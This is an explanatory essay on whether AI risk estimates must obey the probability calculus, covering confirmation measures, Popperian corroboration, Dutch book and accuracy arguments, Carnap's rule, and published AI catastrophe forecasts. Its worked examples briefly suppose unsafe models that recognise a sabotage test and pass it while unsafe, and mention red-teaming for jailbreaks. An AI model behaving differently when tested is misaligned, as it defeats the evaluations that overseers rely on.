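# Whether AI risk judgements must obey one probability calculus or may use context-dependent measures of support

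## What a number in a risk judgement can measure

AI risk assessment means judging how likely advanced AI systems are to cause serious harm, and whether a particular system is safe enough to train or release. Forecasters put probabilities on catastrophe. Evaluators test models and report what the results show. Developers and regulators decide whether to accept safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Most of these people use the language of probability. Philosophers and statisticians have argued for about a century over whether every judgement under uncertainty has to obey the probability calculus, or whether some judgements measure something else and follow different rules.

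Suppose an assessor's report on a new model contains these sentences:

- Catastrophe has probability 0.1.
- This test strongly supports safety.
- The safety hypothesis has survived severe testing.

A probability of 0.1 measures how much confidence to place in a claim, all things considered. "Strongly supports" describes how much difference a single piece of evidence makes. "Survived severe testing" describes how people tried to show that the claim was false, and what happened when they did. A reader could consistently accept any one of these judgements and reject the other two, even though they read like one opinion stated with varying precision.

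### Credence and the probability axioms

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from 0 to 1. The probability axioms constrain how a person's credences fit together. Writing p(A) for the credence in A, they are:

1. p(A) ≥ 0. No claim gets a negative value.
2. p(A) = 1 if A is certain, as "either a catastrophe happens or it does not" is.
3. p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

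A set of credences is coherent if it satisfies all the probability axioms. Since a claim and its negation exclude each other and one of them must be true, p(not A) = 1 − p(A), so an assessor who gives catastrophe a credence of 0.1 must give "no catastrophe" 0.9. If A entails B, then p(A) cannot exceed p(B), so "an AI system causes a catastrophe by 2040" cannot be more probable than "something causes a catastrophe by 2040". The best-known argument for coherence is that someone who breaks these rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The axioms permit a credence in catastrophe of 0.1, 0.9 or one in a million, provided the person's other credences are coherent with it.

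Evidence enters through conditional probability, the credence in a hypothesis h on the supposition that e is true:

p(h | e) = p(h and e) / p(e), where p(e) is above zero.

A line of algebra turns this into Bayes' theorem:

p(h | e) = p(e | h) × p(h) / p(e)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) explains that, by Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence depends on how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and on the prior, which is the hypothesis's probability before considering the evidence.

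Here is an example with invented numbers. An assessor starts with a credence of 0.8 that a model is safe in its stated use. She thinks a safe model would pass a test for sabotage with probability 0.95, and an unsafe one with probability 0.30, because some unsafe models behave well on tests. Her credence that the model will pass is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82, and her credence that it is safe, given a pass, is 0.76 / 0.82, or about 0.93.

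The axioms alone do not require her to change her credence when the model passes. The figure of 0.93 is what she thinks beforehand, on the supposition of a pass. The requirement to change comes from conditionalisation, the rule that on learning e (and nothing else) the new credence in h should equal the old credence in h given e. The axioms govern credences at one moment only, so an assessor who held 0.8 on Monday, saw the model pass, and held 0.2 on Tuesday would satisfy them on both days. *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle 2023) mentions a very liberal view on which coherence at each moment is all that matters, and radical jumps between coherent states of opinion need not be irrational. "Obeying the probability calculus" can therefore mean obeying the axioms alone or obeying conditionalisation as well, and a person can accept the axioms while doubting conditionalisation.

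Philosophers also disagree about what "probability 0.1" describes. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of evidence on probability, took it to be a "degree of confirmation" between evidence and hypothesis. David Lewis, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes, wanted to replace this with "credence or degree of belief". Eagle does not entirely agree with either. He assigns the number to an ideal perspective on the evidence, which need not match anyone's actual attitudes. An assessor's 0.1 could therefore mean what she happens to think or what the evidence warrants, but on all three accounts the number obeys the probability axioms.

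### Popper's die

Saying that evidence strongly supports a hypothesis is different from saying that the hypothesis is highly probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* describes a view that equates the two, on which evidence E confirms hypothesis H to degree r if the argument from E to H has inductive strength r. The philosopher of science Karl Popper showed the problem with this view using the example of a single die throw.

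The die is fair. Someone throws it, looks, and tells you that the number is even.

| Claim | Probability before | Probability after "even" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |
| Not six | 5/6 | 2/3 | −1/6 |
| Six or not six | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Learning that a die landed "even" doubles the probability of "six" and lowers the probability of "not six", but "not six" remains twice as probable as "six". If the degree of support is just the probability after the evidence, then "even" supports "six" and does not support "not six", yet it supports "not six" to a higher degree than "six". Popper compared this to saying that one thing is warm and another is not, but that the second is the warmer of the two.

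The contradiction depends on one substantial assumption, that evidence supports a claim exactly when it raises the claim's probability. Someone who drops this assumption avoids the contradiction, but must then say that "even" supports "not six" rather strongly, which is odd because "even" counts against "not six".

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called Popper's criticism purely verbal. He had a point, since "confirm" has two ordinary senses, and later writers mostly deal with the problem by naming both. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* separates "absolute" confirmation, where the evidence makes a hypothesis highly probable, from "incremental" confirmation, where it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was. Eagle similarly distinguishes overall from incremental support, and according to Maher, in *Confirmation Theory*, many confirmation theorists use "confirms" for the raising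 of probability. But calling the criticism verbal still concedes that there are two quantities, and readers of a risk report need to know which one it gives. From here on, "support" means the incremental quantity, and a confirmation measure is a formula for its strength.

The invented sabotage test shows that two people can agree on how strongly a result supports safety and still disagree on how probable safety is. A colleague of the assessor agrees with her about how safe and unsafe models behave on the test, but starts with a credence of only 0.1 that the model is safe. After the pass, his credence is 0.095 / 0.365, or about 0.26. Both of them think a pass is about 3.2 times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one (the likelihood ratio, 0.95 / 0.30). He can therefore write, without contradicting himself, that the result supports safety and that the model is probably unsafe.

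Support also violates the probability axioms. If the last column of the table measures it, "not six" gets a negative value and the certain claim "six or not six" gets 0 instead of 1. Support can also be higher for a conjunction than for either of its parts. Suppose two safety monitors each have an independent, even chance of working (Popper's own example used coloured counters). You then learn that either both work or neither does. Each monitor's probability of working is still 1/2, but the probability that both work has risen from 1/4 to 1/2. The evidence therefore supports the conjunction but neither of its parts. Credences can't follow this pattern, because a conjunction is never more probable than either conjunct. Yet this involves no incoherence, because every figure in the example comes from credences that satisfy the axioms.

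### Surviving tests

The third sentence in the assessor's report comes close to what Popper called corroboration, which is how well a hypothesis has stood up to severe tests. *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration* (Sprenger 2015) quotes his description of it as "an evaluating report of past performance". Such a report covers how testable the hypothesis is, how severe the tests were and how well it did in them.

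Unlike probability, corroboration can be higher for a bolder claim than for a weaker claim it entails. "The model refuses every request for help with a weapon" entails "the model refuses most requests for help with a weapon", so under the probability axioms the first claim cannot have a higher credence than the second. But the first is easier to refute, because one bad answer is enough, and Popper wanted it to count as better corroborated if a determined search found no such answer. He pointed out that a hypothesis may be very probable simply because it contains little information. For example, the claim that a model will cause no catastrophe in the next few hours is very probable but of little use as a safety finding.

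Unlike support, corroboration depends on how the evidence was obtained. Sprenger reports that Popper and his modern followers require corroborating evidence to come from a sincere and severe effort to refute the hypothesis, which no formula completely captures. A thousand refusals corroborate a model's safety more strongly if a team spent a month hunting for a jailbreak than if someone copied the prompts from a list. A defender of the standard calculus can account for much of this difference through the likelihoods, since an unsafe model is more likely to refuse all the easy prompts than all the hard ones. It is harder to say whether the likelihoods can account for all of it.

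Popper did not think that surviving tests made a hypothesis more worthy of belief. According to Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Popper's leading idea was that evidence does not inductively support even our best science; scientists make conjectures, test them, and discard the ones that fail. Corroboration had a more practical purpose, which Sprenger describes as guiding the choice between competing hypotheses, such as which to build the next experiment on. If the assessor means "survived severe testing" in this strict sense, she has said nothing about how probable it is that the model is safe. A reader's inference that it is probably safe may be sound, but it needs a defence that the test record does not contain.

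Popper's first account of corroboration gave no numerical measure and left degrees of corroboration to the scientist's common sense. The statistician I. J. Good complained that without such a measure nobody could tell sound corroboration judgements from unsound ones. Popper later proposed a formula that is computed from probabilities, though its result is not itself a probability.

### Three departures from a single credence

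An assessor who prefers not to assign a single credence to each claim has three different options, which people often conflate as "rejecting Bayesianism".

An assessor can report a quantity other than her credence that is still computed from coherent credences, as confirmation measures and Popper's formula do. This doesn't conflict with the probability axioms. Support can be negative even though probabilities can't, much as the change in a bank balance can be negative at a bank that forbids overdrafts.

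An assessor can use a weaker structure than a probability. The *Inductive Logic* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a number of such representations have appeared in recent times, and that some have been used in computer systems for tasks like medical diagnosis. One option is a set of coherent credence functions, used when the evidence does not single one out. If the credences in catastrophe range from 0.02 to 0.3, the lowest credence in no catastrophe is 0.7, and the two lower bounds add up to 0.72. Each member of the set satisfies the axioms even though the lower bounds do not, so the assessor has given up only the demand for one precise credence. Dempster-Shafer theory departs further from probability. Its Belief function measures the weight of evidence for a claim, and Belief in a claim and Belief in its negation can add up to less than 1 without being derived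 from any coherent credences. Such Beliefs violate the third axiom if they are read as credences.

Or she can refuse to give a number. This does not violate the axioms, though it does violate the stronger principle that a rational person has a credence in everything she considers. She is also still bound by the numbers she has given to other claims. If she gives 0.1 to a catastrophe by 2040 and declines to give a number for 2050, she is committed to at least 0.1 for a catastrophe by 2050.

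This is why the same figures can be wrong in one report and correct in another, and why a reader can't tell which from the figures alone. Suppose an assessor gives catastrophe 0.1 and no catastrophe 0.8. If these are credences, they are incoherent because they don't sum to 1, and she should fix them. But they are acceptable as values of Belief, where the missing 0.1 is weight that her evidence doesn't assign to either side.

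### Parameters set for the case

Many of these alternatives need a context-dependent parameter, an input that the axioms do not fix and that the assessor sets for the case at hand. The parameter that causes the most trouble is the partition, the list of mutually exclusive possibilities among which she judges a hypothesis. In the earlier sabotage test, a third of the assessor's credence in "unsafe" might belong to models that recognise a test and pass it with probability 0.80, and two thirds to clumsy models that pass with probability 0.05. The weighted average is the 0.30 she used before.

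| Alternative to "safe" | Probability of a pass | Likelihood ratio for "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, of any kind | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| Unsafe and clumsy | 0.05 | 19 |
| Unsafe and test-aware | 0.80 | 1.2 |

The test strongly supports safety against clumsy models, but it is nearly worthless against test-aware ones, which are presumably the ones to worry about. All three rows are correct and come from the same coherent credences. Sprenger suspects that corroboration also has to be relative to the partition, perhaps by comparing a hypothesis with its best-performing rival instead of with all the alternatives lumped together.

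Other parameters include a reliability discount for sources that may be wrong and a rule for handling two sources that contradict each other. The choice of framework can also be a parameter. According to the *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap treated degree of confirmation as relative to a framework, unlike statistical frequency, which is an empirical matter.

Orthodox Bayesian judgements also depend on context, because the prior, like the partition, has to be chosen for the case. Keynes and Carnap hoped to derive probabilities from the logical form of sentences alone, but *Inductive Logic* reports a wide consensus that this cannot work. An assessor who can get the answer she wants through her choice of partition could therefore do the same through her choice of prior.

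The dispute is therefore about which judgements the probability axioms apply to. If the arguments for coherence are sound, the axioms apply to any number offered as a credence, and to the credences used to compute a degree of support, but not to the degree of support itself. It is less clear what they require of a test record, at least until someone relies on that record to judge how likely harm is. It is also not obvious that an assessor with very little evidence must have a precise credence to which the axioms would apply.

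## Checking a set of risk estimates for coherence

Finding incoherence in a set of risk estimates is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster offers these invented figures as her credences:

| Estimates | Rule | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2040: 0.10. No catastrophe by 2040: 0.85. | A claim and its negation add up to 1. | 0.10 + 0.85 = 0.95 |
| Catastrophe by 2040: 0.10. Catastrophe by 2050: 0.08. | A claim is never more probable than one it entails. | 0.08 is below 0.10 |
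| First catastrophe comes from misuse: 0.04. It comes from loss of control: 0.05. One or the other: 0.12. | Mutually exclusive claims add up. | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 |
| Model is unsafe: 0.20. It causes a catastrophe, given that it is unsafe: 0.30. Both: 0.03. | p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A) | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 |

The arithmetic shows that each row contains a mistake, but not which figure is mistaken. It also gives the forecaster no reason to care.

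The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that the view that credences should satisfy the probability axioms is not especially controversial by the standards of philosophy. The reasons for it are more controversial. Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, finds no widely accepted justification, and observes that Bayesians tend to argue for the conclusion in their own ways while dismissing each other's starting assumptions. The three best-known arguments are based on betting losses, the accuracy of credences, and the logic of plausible reasoning.

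### The sure-loss argument

The first row of the table can be checked with two hypothetical tickets, one that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens by 2040 and one that pays $1 if none does. The forecaster treats her credences as fair prices, so she will buy or sell the first ticket for $0.10 and the second for $0.85. A bookmaker buys one of each from her.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
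| She receives for both tickets | $0.95 | $0.95 |
| She pays out | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Net result | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

The bookmaker needs to know only her prices, not anything about AI. If the prices had added up to more than 1, he would have sold her both tickets instead. A set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926), which mentions it only in passing. Bruno de Finetti, who identified credences with betting prices, later called credences "coherent" if nobody can exploit them in this way.

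Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Someone with credence q in a claim should be willing to buy or sell, for $q, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.
2. If she should accept each of several bets, she should accept them all together.
3. If her prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses her money whatever happens.
4. If her prices satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices does so.
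5. It is irrational to be open to a sure loss that one could have avoided.
6. So credences should satisfy the probability axioms.

Steps 3 and 4 are theorems, given careful definitions of "bet" and "sure loss". Step 4 matters because avoiding sure losses would be no reason to be coherent if coherent people faced them too.

The other premises are easier to doubt. One is the premise about accepting bets together, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle. The Stanford entry gives a counterexample in which a man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus home. He might risk $2 on either of two bets, but not on both, because he might then have to walk. Defenders usually reply by stating the bets in units of utility (how much the person values each outcome) instead of dollars. They then have to assume that the utilities of separate bets add up.

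The premise about prices assumes that a person would buy or sell a given ticket at the same price. Hájek also starts from this assumption, valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents, but says he will relax it. A forecaster with little evidence might pay up to $0.10 for the catastrophe ticket and up to $0.85 for the other, but refuse to sell either at those prices. Nobody can be sure of profiting from trades with her, since anyone who sells her both tickets for $0.95 must pay her $1.

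Brian Hedden noticed a subtler problem with the same premise. Suppose the forecaster weights each net outcome of a sale by her credence in it. If she sells the "no catastrophe" ticket for $0.85, she gains $0.85 if there is a catastrophe and loses $0.15 if there isn't. Her expected gain is 0.10 × 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.15, or about −$0.04, so she refuses. Her break-even prices for the two tickets are about $0.105 and $0.895, which add up to 1. She therefore bets exactly like a coherent person, even though her stated credences are incoherent. To conclude that she would sell at $0.10 and $0.85, the argument has to assume that her credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, which is part of what it was supposed to prove.

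### Refusing to bet

The forecaster can also avoid the loss by refusing to bet. If she does bet, a generous bookmaker might sell her both tickets for $0.95 in total, so that her incoherence gives her a sure gain. Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and asks why the possible loss should count against incoherence if the possible gain does not count in its favour. He answers that people should accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent forecaster with credences of 0.10 and 0.90 would also buy the tickets at $0.10 and $0.85, because the first price is fair and the second is a bargain, so she would get the sure gain without being open to the sure loss.

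Ramsey's remarks suggest a reply that doesn't require a bookmaker. He wrote that someone who broke the laws of probability would make choices that depended on the precise form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". Suppose a ministry has two programmes. One brings 100 units of benefit if there is a catastrophe by 2040, and the other brings 100 units if there isn't. An official who assesses them separately, at credences of 0.10 and 0.85, values them at 10 and 85 units, or 95 in total. She would swap the pair for a programme certain to bring 96, even though the pair is certain to bring 100. She can't avoid this mistake by refusing to bet, because her job is to allocate the budget.

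This reply still relies on adding up the values of separate options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, under idealised assumptions about how credences guide choices, the argument shows a defect in how an incoherent person evaluates options. This does not mean that incoherence is always irrational, all things considered. For instance, coherence requires credence 1 in every logical truth, which nobody can manage. Someone who hasn't seen the proof of a difficult theorem may reasonably be only 60% confident in it.

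If "catastrophe" means that everyone dies, betting prices can't measure how probable anyone thinks it is. No buyer can ever collect on the catastrophe ticket, so it is worthless to him whatever his credence, and a seller risks nothing by selling it. A forum post, *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, suggests treating every decision as a choice among bets from an imaginary bookmaker who "pays out in utility whether you live or die". This removes money from the bets, but it is hard to see what receiving utility after death would mean.

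A simpler repair is to replace the claim "this model will cause extinction" with "this model would cause extinction if nobody intervened". The second claim matters for a decision about safeguards, because a safeguard is valuable if the model would kill everyone without it. When the claim is true and people act on it, they can survive to benefit. Someone who wants a credence in extinction itself, with no decision attached, needs an argument that does not rely on betting.

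### The accuracy argument

The accuracy argument is of that kind. James Joyce developed it in 1998, and Richard Pettigrew and others have since extended it. It assumes that a credence is better the closer it is to the truth, where the ideal credence is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The Brier score measures this distance by squaring the gap between each credence and its ideal value and adding the squares, so a lower score is better.

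| Credences in catastrophe and no catastrophe | Penalty if catastrophe | Penalty if no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.85 | 1.5325 | 0.0325 |
| 0.125 and 0.875 | 1.53125 | 0.03125 |

The coherent pair has a lower penalty in both columns. The forecaster can therefore know, without learning anything about AI, that the coherent pair would be more accurate than her own credences however things turn out. Philosophers say that the coherent pair dominates hers.

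The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states a theorem that extends this result to every continuous, strictly proper measure of accuracy. A measure is strictly proper if, when expected accuracy is calculated from any coherent set of credences, that set scores better than every other. On any such measure, every incoherent set has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. The argument's further premise is that it is irrational to keep dominated credences when an undominated improvement is available.

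The improvement is only 0.00125, but the argument doesn't depend on its size. A more serious problem is that the dominating pairs may not fit the forecaster's evidence. Under the Brier score, the only coherent pairs that dominate hers put catastrophe between about 0.125 and 0.127. If she had excellent evidence for 0.10 and had been careless about the other figure, the sensible correction would be 0.10 and 0.90. But that pair doesn't dominate her original one, because it is less accurate if a catastrophe happens, with a penalty of 1.62. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised this objection using the example of a trick coin. They asked why being dominated should trouble someone if every dominating alternative fits the evidence worse. Joyce and Pettigrew have both replied, but even if their replies succeed, an assessor shouldn't treat the nearest dominating pair as a recommended correction.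 The theorem shows that the pair of estimates is faulty, but the assessor still has to go back to the evidence to decide which estimate to change.

Which changes count as improvements may also depend on the accuracy measure. A change that improves a forecaster's estimates under one measure can risk a very bad score under another, and if she has no reason to prefer either measure, she might keep her original estimates.

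Another objection is that some credences affect the facts they are about. In the standard example, a mind-reader makes a claim true or false depending on your credence in it, and does so in a way that makes one particular incoherent set of credences highly accurate. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that dominance reasoning fails there, and restrict it to cases where holding a credence does not influence the facts. Forecasts of AI catastrophe may come close to breaking this restriction, since an alarming forecast can prompt precautions that make the catastrophe less likely. But publishing a forecast is a different act from holding a credence, so a forecaster can hold a coherent credence in private and consider separately what announcing it would do.

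The accuracy argument also gives no reason to have a credence at all. If the forecaster deletes her figure for "no catastrophe", her total penalty falls to 0.81 or 0.01, which is lower than in either row of the table. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem, because she could then improve her average by stating credences only in claims that are certain to be true. Jennifer Carr raised this problem in 2015, and it remains a difficulty for the argument. The dominance theorem compares sets of credences over the same list of claims and doesn't determine which claims should be on the list.

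### Cox's theorem and the credence assumption

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the probability calculus from conditions on plausible reasoning, without mentioning bets or accuracy. Vaden Masrani (2021), in *The Credence Assumption*, takes a compact statement of the conditions from the philosopher Mark Colyvan:

1. Belief is a real-valued function, so each claim gets a single number.
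2. The number for "not A" depends only on the number for A.
3. The number for "A and B" depends only on the number for A given B and the number for B.

Most of the work comes from the condition on conjunctions. Let F be the rule that combines the two numbers into the number for the conjunction. Since "(A and B) and C" is the same claim as "A and (B and C)", F has to give the same answer in either order:

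F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is also smooth and increasing, it must be multiplication on some scale. We can therefore rescale the plausibilities to satisfy p(A and B) = p(A given B) × p(B), with 1 for certainty and 0 for impossibility. The condition on negation and the fact that a double negation changes nothing then give p(A)^m + p(not A)^m = 1 for some positive number m. A further rescaling makes m equal to 1, which gives the ordinary probability calculus.

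Because of the rescaling, Cox's theorem does not rule out the forecaster's 0.10 and 0.85 by themselves. If m is about 0.877, the two figures rescale to 0.133 and 0.867, which add up to 1, so she could be coherent on an unusual scale. Her figures are incoherent only if she means them on the usual scale, which a reader will assume she does.

In 1999, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a gap in the derivation. He constructed a measure of plausibility, on a finite set of claims, that satisfies Cox's conditions but is not a rescaled probability. The equation for F forces multiplication only if it holds over a dense range of values, and a short list of claims supplies only a few. Defenders can require that the rule also work for a much richer set of claims, or add further conditions of common sense. Both repairs are reasonable for a general system of reasoning, but they are harder to impose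 on an assessor who wants to judge only eight claims. A later post, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, announces a different uniqueness theorem, which its author thinks strengthens the Bayesian case.

Masrani disputes the condition that each claim gets a single number, which he calls the credence assumption. He was answering people who had argued that anyone without probabilities for hypotheses about the far future is open to Dutch books and accuracy domination. He replies that no law of nature requires the assumption, and that the supposed laws of rationality don't apply to someone who declines to make it. He quotes Kevin Van Horn, whose guide to Cox's theorem is otherwise sympathetic to it, as saying that the assumption makes any two claims comparable, so that either one is more plausible than the other or they are equally plausible. It is not obvious that a reasonable person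 must be able to compare "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040" with "there is life on Europa". Masrani later defended a Popperian view against probabilities of AI doom in a podcast debate, Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024).

He is right that none of the three arguments requires anyone to have a credence in everything. Each assumes a person who already has numbers, whether prices, credences or plausibilities. Norton makes the related complaint that Cox's conditions seem necessary only to people who already believe that degrees of belief are probabilities.

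But Masrani is wrong that the other two arguments rest on Cox's theorem. The Dutch book theorem applies to anyone who posts betting prices, including someone who doesn't believe credences exist. And a forecaster who publishes 0.10 and 0.85 as her credences has already made the credence assumption for those two claims, so she can't reject it when someone adds the two numbers.

An unnamed commenter on Masrani's forum post *re longtermism a response to the ea forum part 2* made a similar reply. The commenter would give up credences as a description of belief, but argued that willingness to bet should still follow the laws of probability, and challenged Masrani to state the odds at which he would buy and sell bets on an event and on its negation. The comment is now marked as no longer endorsed by its author. Masrani could decline to bet, or quote a selling price above his buying price. If he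 quoted a single price for each bet, the two prices would have to add up to the payout.

### What coherence leaves open

A forecaster can pass all these checks and still hold almost any view about AI risk. Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025), in *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, distinguish the calculation problem of how to get one probability from others from the measurement problem of what value to start with. The standard axioms solve only the calculation problem. For example, the rules in Carnap's λ-continuum for learning from repeated cases all satisfy the axioms, but they can give very different probabilities from the same evidence.

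Suppose the cases fall into k types, and an assessor has seen n cases, of which n_i were of type i. Carnap's rule gives the next case this probability of being of type i:

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The assessor chooses a positive number λ. The result is a weighted average of the frequency she has observed, n_i/n, and an even split among the k types, 1/k. λ is the weight given to the even split, counted in imaginary cases. With k = 2 and λ = 2, she reasons as though she had seen one case of each type before the record began.

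Suppose a developer has deployed systems 100 times without a catastrophe. There are two types of outcome, so k = 2, and n_i for catastrophe is 0.

| λ | Catastrophe on the first deployment | Catastrophe on the next, after 100 without one | Probability, at the start, of 100 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 50% | 8% | about one in a billion |

All three assessors are coherent and conditionalise. They have seen the same record, but their estimates for the next deployment differ by a factor of more than 80. No Dutch book or accuracy theorem favours one of them over the others.

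The rule also permits assessors who hardly learn at all. As λ grows without limit, the probability approaches 1/2 for a record of any length. Norton describes how Carnap ran into this problem when he gave equal probability to every complete description of which individuals have some property. Seeing the property in two individuals then made no difference to the probability of finding it in a third. Carnap readjusted the probabilities so that instances would count. Norton concludes that the support for learning from instances came from this added assumption, not from the probability calculus.

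Fiorillo and colleagues want to close the gap by spreading probability equally over indivisible possibilities. They accept that if an assessor distinguishes only A and not-A, then A gets 1/2 whatever it is, and they blame any absurd result on her choice of possibilities. But she still has to make that choice, and it affects the answer just as λ does. In the deployment example, k = 2 gives a catastrophe on the first deployment a probability of 1/2, which very few people believe. If she instead lists ten types of outcome, only one of them catastrophic, then λ = 2 gives 0.2% after the 100 deployments rather than 1%.

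A small λ suits processes whose cases probably all go the same way, such as whether a piece of software crashes when given the same input again. A large λ suits processes more like tossing a roughly fair coin. An assessor can coherently use 0.2 for one problem and 20 for another, provided her credences about the two problems fit together. The rule may not suit a problem at all, since it treats every deployment alike. If the first 100 systems were much less capable than the next, the record deserves less weight than any of these formulas gives it.

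### Changing λ partway through

Suppose the assessor starts with λ = 2 and sees 100 deployments without a catastrophe. She finds the resulting estimate of 1% uncomfortably low, so she switches to λ = 20 and reports 8%. Her credences are coherent at every moment, but the switch violates conditionalisation. At the start, her credence in a catastrophe on deployment 101, given 100 deployments without one, was 1/102, and conditionalisation required her to report that figure.

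If she planned the switch in advance, a bookmaker can exploit it. (The catastrophe must leave people alive to settle the bets.) Before the first deployment, she sells him a ticket that pays $10,000 if deployment 101 causes a catastrophe. She charges $98, which she considers fair, and they agree to cancel the sale if any of the first 100 deployments causes a catastrophe. If the first 100 go well, she will value the same ticket at $833 and buy it back from him at that price, losing $735. To profit in the other case too, the bookmaker also sells her, for $7.28, a ticket that pays $735 if the first 100 go well. She considers this price fair because her credence that they will go well is 1/101. She loses $7.28 overall whether or not the first 100 go well.

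This follows a strategy that David Lewis devised for conditionalisation in general. Its main limitation, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out, is that the bookmaker has to know at the start that she will switch, and how. If she just changes her mind after the hundredth deployment, he could not have set up the bets. He also needs a complete list of the things she might learn, with no overlaps, but evaluators of a new system sometimes learn things that nobody had thought to list. *Radical Probabilism*, a forum post defending a looser form of Bayesianism, goes further and holds that almost any change of credence can be rational, so long as the person is not open to a Dutch book.

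An assessor who is unsure about λ can spread her credence over several values from the start instead of switching between them later. Her credences will then be coherent, because any weighted average of coherent credence functions is coherent. Suppose she gives a third of her credence to each of the three values in the table and conditionalises as the record grows. After 100 deployments without a catastrophe, about 97% of her credence is on λ = 0.2, 3% is on λ = 2, and almost none is on λ = 20, because such a record is extremely improbable if λ = 20. Her credence in a catastrophe on the next deployment is about 0.13%.

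The record therefore favours smaller values of λ, but she raised λ to 20. She may still have a good reason to report 8%, such as realising that the next system is quite unlike the others. In that case she has replaced her model of the problem, and her report should give both figures and explain why she abandoned the first.

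## Stating a forecast of catastrophe without a track record

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe run from a small fraction of 1% to more than 50%. Any of them could belong to a coherent set of credences, so readers can't choose between them by checking for coherence. Readers also can't check the forecasters' past accuracy, as they can with most kinds of forecast, because nobody has a record of predicting human extinctions.

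### The published estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected several of the best-documented figures. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the tournament's figures for AI. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together two groups of 11 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes that project. The institute also runs a standing panel of experts and published its answers from May and June 2026 in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

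The commentator Richard Hanania reports the results of a December 2024 survey of researchers, without giving a deadline. In a September 2026 *Financial Times* column, the economist Tim Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems make the forecasts.

| Who and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
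| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%; top quarter 1% or more |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median 0.1% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median 25% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Median 10%; middle half from 1% to 25% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 in which over 10% of people die within five years | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
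| AIRO's AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Under 5% |

Some of the spread comes from the wording. The tournament's participants gave extinction a 0.38% chance, but The Irish Times reports that they gave a 2.1% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but under a much looser definition, in which "catastrophic" could mean $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms.

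Forecasters also make different assumptions about the world in which the catastrophe would happen. The panel's median is five times higher if AI progress is rapid, so two people who agree about how dangerous rapid progress would be can publish very different figures if they disagree about how likely it is. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster thinks AI would be safe if left alone. A reader commenting on Hanania's article suggests that some optimists expect governments to ban or seriously restrict the technology.

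Differences in wording don't explain all of the disagreement. The AI experts and the superforecasters in the tournament answered the same question, and the upper-quartile expert's figure was at least 100 times the lower-quartile superforecaster's. They had spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few of them changed their minds.

### Where "more than 10%" came from

In September 2026 a figure of "more than 10%" reached a far larger audience than any of these surveys, and newspapers disagreed about who had said it and what period it covered. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the two original posts. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment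 science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

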